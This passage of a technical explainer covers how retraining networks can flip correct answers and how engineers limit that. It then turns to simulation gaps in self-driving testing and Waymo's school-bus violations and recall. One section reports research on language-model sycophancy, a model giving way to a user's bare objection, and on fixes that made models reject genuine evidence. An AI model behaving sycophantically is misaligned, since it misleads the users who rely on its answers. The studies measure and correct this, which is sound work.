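| Water on the lens | −0.28 |
| Speed blur | −1.01 |

Bright light alone accounts for 60% of the overall gain. The two declines are small enough to be due to chance, especially since every condition uses the same 100 photographs. The overall figure is the mean of these seven rows, so it apparently leaves out the unedited photographs, where a side effect would matter most.

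The declines led Zhu and colleagues to examine the remaining failures. Many involved orange cones, which made up only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training images. They recoloured blue cones orange and retrained the network, again including a tenth of the original images. Mean AP on orange cones rose from 50% to 66%, and they report that performance in the other conditions held steady. But they compared averages and did not count flips. The first place to look for flips would be the network's answers on real blue cones, because it had been trained on blue cones recoloured orange.

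### Replaying old data and copying the old network

Zhu and colleagues used replay, which mixes old training data into the new, when they kept a tenth of the original images. If a team replays ρ old examples for every new one, training takes 1 + ρ times as much computation, as Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Larger training steps may offset some of the extra computation. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replay allows such steps without much forgetting, so the network reaches its target on the new data sooner.

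Replay also needs suitable old data, which a team repairing someone else's model may not have. *Replay on Demand* (2026) used public text in place of the Qwen models' unpublished training data. This reduced forgetting substantially, but loss on held-out text became a less reliable indicator of which abilities the model had kept.

Distillation uses the old network itself. For each training example, it adds a penalty for moving away from the old network's output. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, used

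λ · [α + β · 1(old network right)] · ½ ‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

where the indicator 1(…) equals one if the old network classified x correctly and zero otherwise. The factor β gives extra protection to right answers. Running the old network as well raises the cost of ordinary training by about half, according to Riemer and colleagues. The increase is much smaller if the training changes only a small add-on to the network.

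Ghiani and colleagues updated detectors of malicious Android apps every three months and counted the malware that each update missed but the previous version had caught. The table gives results for two collections of apps.

| Training data for each update | Malware lost, ELSA | Recall, ELSA | Malware lost, Tesseract | Recall, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
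| New apps and 200 stored old ones | 2.76% | 83.2% | 2.28% | 85.7% |
| New apps only, with distillation | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| New apps and all old ones | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

Keeping all the old data gave the highest recall on both collections and nearly the fewest losses on one of them. Most teams repairing their own network can keep all their data, but malware companies may not be able to because they can have billions of samples.

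Distillation cut the losses by two thirds on ELSA and two fifths on Tesseract, but it also lowered recall on Tesseract by 3.6 points. Recall may have dropped because the new network also learned to copy the old one's mistakes. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty has a weight of 1.5 where the old network was right and 1 where it was wrong. In a repair, the old network gets most of the family's cases wrong, so it makes sense to leave those out of the penalty.

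### Preserving margins

A network that sorts images into classes gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the right class's score minus the best score among the others, and an answer with a small margin flips easily. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) deals with updates that add new classes, which tend to shrink the margins of the old ones. The method adds a constant to the score of every new class during training and removes it afterwards. For an image from an old class, the right class must then outscore every new class by more than that constant, so the network learns wider margins for old classes. The method also distils from two networks, the old one and a reference network trained on all the classes.

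The old network trained on half the classes in each data set, and the new one trained on all of them. The negative flips are on images from the old classes.

| | CIFAR100, plain update | CIFAR100, margins preserved | ImageNet, plain update | ImageNet, margins preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative flips | 14.04% | 9.26% | 9.15% | 6.09% |
| Error, old classes | 40.40% | 34.32% | 28.40% | 24.68% |
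| Error, all classes | 39.12% | 38.55% | 32.88% | 32.76% |

Negative flips fell by a third on both data sets, more than with distillation from an ensemble of eight new networks and the old one. The overall error barely changed, but old and new classes each make up half the test images, so the error on new classes must have risen from 37.8% to 42.8% on CIFAR100 and from 37.4% to 40.8% on ImageNet. The method protected the old classes largely by increasing errors on the new ones. It also requires training the reference network and tuning the constant. Ricci and colleagues did not test repairs that add no classes, such as the close-car family.

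### Setting a limit on flips

A limit on negative flips, which are correct answers that become wrong after retraining, makes explicit the trade-off between fixing a failure and keeping correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, applied such a limit to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The model often guessed when none of the options was right. Retraining had to teach it to choose "none of the above" in those cases without losing answers it already got right.

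Zhang trained a small classifier to score how answerable each question looks, without changing the model's weights. If the score falls below a threshold, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer. Zhang set the threshold as high as possible while keeping lost answers on separate calibration questions within a limit. The table shows results on about 5,600 answerable and 5,100 unanswerable test questions.

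| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 54.6% | – | – |
| Classifier, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, losses of 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Retraining with an image-matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary retraining | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

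A strict limit prevents most of the possible improvement. The classifier can never correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, and it needs a safe alternative output. A quiz program can always choose "none of the above", but a car that brakes whenever its network is unsure creates a new hazard.

Retraining with the image-matching signal lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points. The model lost 62 answers it had previously gotten right, including 17 of the 57 that the previous round of training had corrected. It therefore lost 30% of those recent corrections, while all 62 losses amount to about 1% of the answerable questions. Recent repairs may be particularly fragile, so a team should keep the cases that each repair fixed and rerun them after every later repair.

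### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu tested whether the models' outputs could reveal negative flips. They studied six updates of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals used one model, such as its confidence in its answer or how widely it spread its attention over the input. Others compared the two versions, such as how much their probabilities or internal activity differed.

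They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The table gives the range over five of the six updates, leaving out Llama 2 to Llama 3 because it was too big a jump to compare. "Likelihood drift" measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one.

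| Test | Low confidence, where the old model was right | Low confidence, all questions | Likelihood drift, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 | 0.52–0.76 |
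| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.51–0.72 |

The results in the first column depend on already knowing which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, confidence is a weak signal on MMLU-Pro, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the best of three examples, this caught 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it caught more than a quarter of the flips, but accuracy stayed level or fell slightly because the old model got some of the questions sent back to it wrong. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team using the method on a new update should expect weaker results.

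A more dependable method for testing before release is to run both networks on a large collection of unlabelled cases and label only those where their answers differ. Flips can occur only in those cases, so labelling them is enough to count every flip in both directions.

### When the correction goes too far

A network can also apply its new behaviour where it doesn't belong, which Forge's negative and boundary variants are meant to prevent. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in fixes for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give way when a user objects without offering a reason. They asked a model a question. If it answered correctly, the user expressed doubt and suggested a wrong answer. If it answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. The model should change its answer only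 in the second case.

They trained models on preferred and rejected responses to one kind of conversation, the other, or both. These are the changes, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of fact-checking questions:

| Behaviour taught | Gives way to a bare objection | Accepts evidence in a reference note | Accepts evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a right answer under pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
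| Correct a wrong answer given evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

The first repair made the model more stubborn in general. A test of sycophancy alone would have counted it as the best of the three. Teaching both behaviours kept most of the benefit and removed the harm. (The questions a model first gets wrong are not the same before and after training, so these are not flip rates on fixed cases, but that is unlikely to explain drops of about 50 points.)

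The results varied across four models and four sets of questions. Training on pressure alone reduced sycophancy in 12 of the 16 combinations. Sycophancy rose in the other four, which all involved Qwen3-8B, a model that seldom gave way to pressure before the training. In nine of the 12 combinations where sycophancy fell, the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one form. However, on questions about little-known people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1 both less sycophantic and more willing to accept evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence still failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations.

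Ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this damage either. When Ma and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.2-3B to resist pressure, its accuracy on the fact-checking questions rose by 2.0 points, but its acceptance of reference notes fell by 18.1. Part of the reason may be that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. On one set of questions, the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour had between 32 and 45 in common, depending on the model.

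### A release rule

A team can turn these checks into a rule, as long as it sets the limits before seeing the results. The numbers below are only examples.

| Cases | The team rejects the new network if |
|---|---|
| Faults that must never return: the original scenes and 300 new scenes from each family | It fails on any of them |
| Cases just outside the repaired family, where the correction would be wrong | It does worse than the old network by more than 1 point |
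| Each important group, such as rain, night or one type of road user | The losses exceed the gains by more than chance would explain |
| At least 1,000 generic cases | Negative flips exceed 3%, or McNemar's test does not support a gain |

The first list should be short and contain only faults that could seriously hurt someone, such as driving past a stopped school bus. A network that fails on 0.1% of the scenes in a family has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 scenes, so a long list would block almost every release. For a vehicle, the test should usually check whether the car behaves dangerously, since a missed detection in one frame may do no harm. For a language model, the team should run each case several times and count any failure.

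The team also has to look at every negative flip among the generic cases, because the first list may be incomplete. The example with 50 positive and 30 negative flips just meets the 3% limit and passes McNemar's test. But if 28 of the 30 negative flips are phantom boxes around distant signs and two are missed cars 8 metres ahead, the team should still reject the network, reproduce the two misses and look for their cause.

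## Whether a fix made in simulation holds on the road

Most of the tests in such a release rule have to run in a simulator, because collecting 300 new scenes from each family on real roads would be slow and sometimes dangerous. If all five rings of tests are simulated, none of them covers real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, explains that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and gives false confidence. A repaired network can therefore pass every simulated test and still have its real fault. The survey also describes how a simulator with faults of its own raises false alarms, which lead engineers to work on failures that never happen on the road. In that case, the family may be built around a fault that doesn't exist.

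### How a simulated family can miss the fault

Simulated images may misrepresent the detail that causes a failure. TaxiNet steered badly when the aircraft's own shadow crossed the camera's view, and a simulator that drew no shadows would not have revealed this. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the things that are costly or difficult to reproduce. They judged a simulator by its purpose, since one adequate for testing how a car plans its route may be useless for testing how it interprets camera images. The driver-monitoring networks of Fahmy and colleagues gained most from the more realistic simulator, which fits this view, although that simulator also had more settings to vary.

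A family of scenarios can vary only what the simulator represents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. An engineer could vary the officer's gestures, clothing and position thousands of times without producing that situation, unless the family also had a parameter for when the view is blocked.

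Simulated road users often follow a script. If the other drivers always give way, a network that pushes into gaps looks safe. If they never brake, the simulation produces crashes that a real driver would have prevented.

Finally, something outside the network, such as the planning code, the map, a slow computer or a person, may have caused the failure. Giving the controller true values instead of the network's estimates, as in the TaxiNet study, can show whether the network was the cause, but this test covers only the parts that the simulation includes.

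### The same pedestrian in simulation and on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap between simulation and the real world by running the same Scenic scenario in a simulator and on a test track in California. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. The simulator used a digital copy of the track made from laser scans and photographs.

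In the scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated partway and then walked on. The program drew three quantities uniformly at random: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

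Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases, and only 2% were unsafe. They chose seven cases to run on a track, where a motorised pulley pulled a dummy across the road.

| Simulated result | Closest distance, simulated (m) | Closest distance, track runs (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
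| Safe, near unsafe cases | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Safe, near unsafe cases | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Track results matched the simulator's label in 5 of 8 runs of the cases labeled unsafe (62.5%) and 14 of 15 runs of those labeled safe (93.3%). In one of those five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. Because repeated runs of one case are not independent, counting cases is fairer than counting runs. The two cases that failed most often on the track were the two labeled unsafe, which would happen by chance 1 time in 21. The simulator's labels therefore probably reflected a real difference in safety, but its distance predictions were poor.

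The number of real failures missed in simulation is much less clear. If 1 in 15 runs of all the cases classified as safe would fail on the track, those cases would produce about five times as many real failures as the cases classified as unsafe, because they make up 98% of the total. A family built from the simulated failures would then cover only about a sixth of the real ones. The true coverage is probably much better, since 10 of the 15 runs came from cases chosen because they were close to unsafe ones, but 15 runs are too few to establish that.

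Some of the disagreement came from the track. The pulley had no automatic trigger, so someone started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. Averaged along the route, the simulated paths still differed from the real one by the equivalent of about 0.9 to 1.4 metres. They differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4 metres, because Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, did not behave identically each time. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely.

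The experiment could not measure the effect of scripted road users. The simulated pedestrian ignored the car, but so did the dummy.

Replays of the six unsafe track runs suggested three causes. In four runs, the planning software switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, where the car hit the dummy, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Retraining the detector on pedestrians would have addressed only this last run, though it was the most serious. Both cases that failed repeatedly had different causes in different runs, so reproducing a failure once is not enough to diagnose it. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated failures may have had other causes.

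The study also involved no retraining, so it shows that simulation can find real failures but not that a repair made in simulation removes them. Testing a repair would mean running the old and new software on the same track cases. If an unsafe case fails in 62.5% of runs before the repair, five clean runs afterwards are strong evidence of improvement, because the old software would have less than a 1% chance of producing them. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and they could complete around 25 runs in another half day. At that rate, the 59 clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 5% would take nearly two days, including setup.

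A more recent paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025), used a small indoor vehicle with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to compare pure simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulation, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another. The partly simulated tests can help locate the cause. If a failure disappears when a real vehicle replaces the simulated one but the surroundings stay virtual, the simulator's model of the vehicle is a more likely cause than its images.

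### How Waymo varies recorded events

Waymo has long generated scenario families from single events. To teach its cars to turn left at a flashing yellow arrow, engineers recreated one difficult turn in simulation and altered the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the lights to produce thousands of variations, a process Waymo calls fuzzing (Waymo, 2017). They also ran the new skill at every intersection of this type that the cars had encountered, including more than 60 in Chandler, Arizona, which tests whether the skill transfers to other places.

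The company also uses its private track to check the simulator. According to Waymo (2020), engineers recreated on the track scenarios that the cars had already completed in simulation, and could also turn one track test into hundreds of simulated variations within seconds. Waymo (2021) described a check on the distribution *P*, using the example of a driver who follows too closely. As engineers simulate more variations, the mix of outcomes should approach the mix seen on real roads. This check works well for common outcomes but is weak for rare ones, because there are few real cases to compare with.

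In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generator that learned from video what the world looks like. According to Waymo (2026), it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's own driving, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also move other road users, redraw the road, change the traffic lights, or ask in words for snow, night or an elephant. The model fills in parts of the scene that the original cameras never recorded. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded street lack those parts, so they break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route.

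That ability lets engineers build more varied families of scenarios, but it makes the labels less certain. An engineer who moves a vehicle by a set distance knows what changed, whereas a request in words leaves many details to the model. A generated school bus could look convincing to a person and still flash its lights in a pattern that no real bus uses, and a network trained on it would learn the wrong signal. Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no figures for how often the cars behave the same way in generated scenes as in real ones.

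### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US school buses stop traffic with flashing red lights and a swing-out stop sign. By December 2025, Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May in which Waymo cars drove past stopped buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). One of them, on 22 September, led the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, stopped, and then drove around its front, close to students getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

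The Austin school district's lawyers told the company that the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since the school year began (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

In October, Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to the August release, which had changed how the software predicted other road users. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December, the cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but it caused this behaviour only after the new prediction method arrived. The fix stopped the software from putting that feature ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo validated the fix and deployed it between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software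 by the time of the filing.

The car could recognise the bus, stop for it and then decide to leave, so more pictures of school buses would not have repaired this fault. A useful family of scenarios would have varied how long the bus stood there, where the car waited and what the surrounding traffic did. There appears to be no public account of whether Waymo built such a family or retrained a network, and the recall report mentions neither. A change of priorities could be a few lines of ordinary code, with no retraining. The case therefore isn't evidence for or against retraining on scenario families.

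Other causes were probably involved, since at least one Atlanta incident took place in May, three months before the August release. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December, after the fix, Waymo met the Austin district to review data collected on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo said in a statement carried in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it was reviewing what it had learned. This suggests that Waymo had not ruled out trouble recognising the lights. Waymo did not say whether it used the data for training.

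### The car that stopped and asked

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an encounter between an empty Waymo car and an oncoming school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

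For a failure of this kind, three things have to happen in the same encounter:

P(failure) = P(car asks) × P(wrong answer | it asks) × P(car obeys | wrong answer)

Retraining on varied pictures of buses might reduce the first factor by making the car more certain of what it sees, but it would not affect the second and might not affect the third. So a family that varied only the camera scenes would not have covered this failure. The family would also need the worker's answer as a parameter, including wrong and late answers, so that engineers could test whether the car moves when the answer contradicts what its cameras show. It should also include drivers who break the law, since six vehicles in all passed this bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

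### Counting incidents before and after the fix

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout continued until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. The old software can't explain the twentieth violation, which happened on 1 December, after the rollout ended. The bus in that case had already been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

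*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 documented incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. At least four had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If school holidays took up about three of the nine and a half weeks after the rollout, the old rate would have produced about ten violations in Austin, and the probability of four or fewer would be about 3%. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" is therefore plausible, but this calculation assumes that the counts were complete and that the cars drove about as much as before.

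Waymo also says its cars pass safely through thousands of school bus encounters a week. If one encounter in 1,000 still led to a violation after the fix, the cars would commit several a week, but a validation test of 300 random encounters would probably include none.

The regulator opened a recall query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the rollout. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as aiming to identify what caused the later ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding and that the number of incidents is not public.

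A majority after the fix sounds damning, but the two periods differ greatly in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release in mid-September and the end of the rollout, and about 50 weeks between then and the query. More than half of the incidents would fall in the later period as long as

weekly rate after / weekly rate before > 9 / 50 = 18%.

The rate could have dropped by four fifths and still produced a majority. School holidays, incidents from before September, and growth in the number of trips would change this figure. The later incidents also might not come from the August fault, since the fix may have removed that fault completely and left others, such as wrong answers from remote workers.

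The Straits Times reported Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, because Austin's buses carry cameras and a return to the autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week would have been hard to overlook. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and the first known event caused by the August fault led to none. Even if the violations have stopped, the improvement came months after the November fix, so later software, better instructions for remote workers or a change in where and when the cars drive could each explain it.

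NHTSA has asked Waymo for data that could separate these explanations. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025, requests the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, the software version at each incident, video of any remote assistance, and all related simulations and design changes. With the same data for 2026, an engineer could calculate failures per encounter for each software version and separately count the cases in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.
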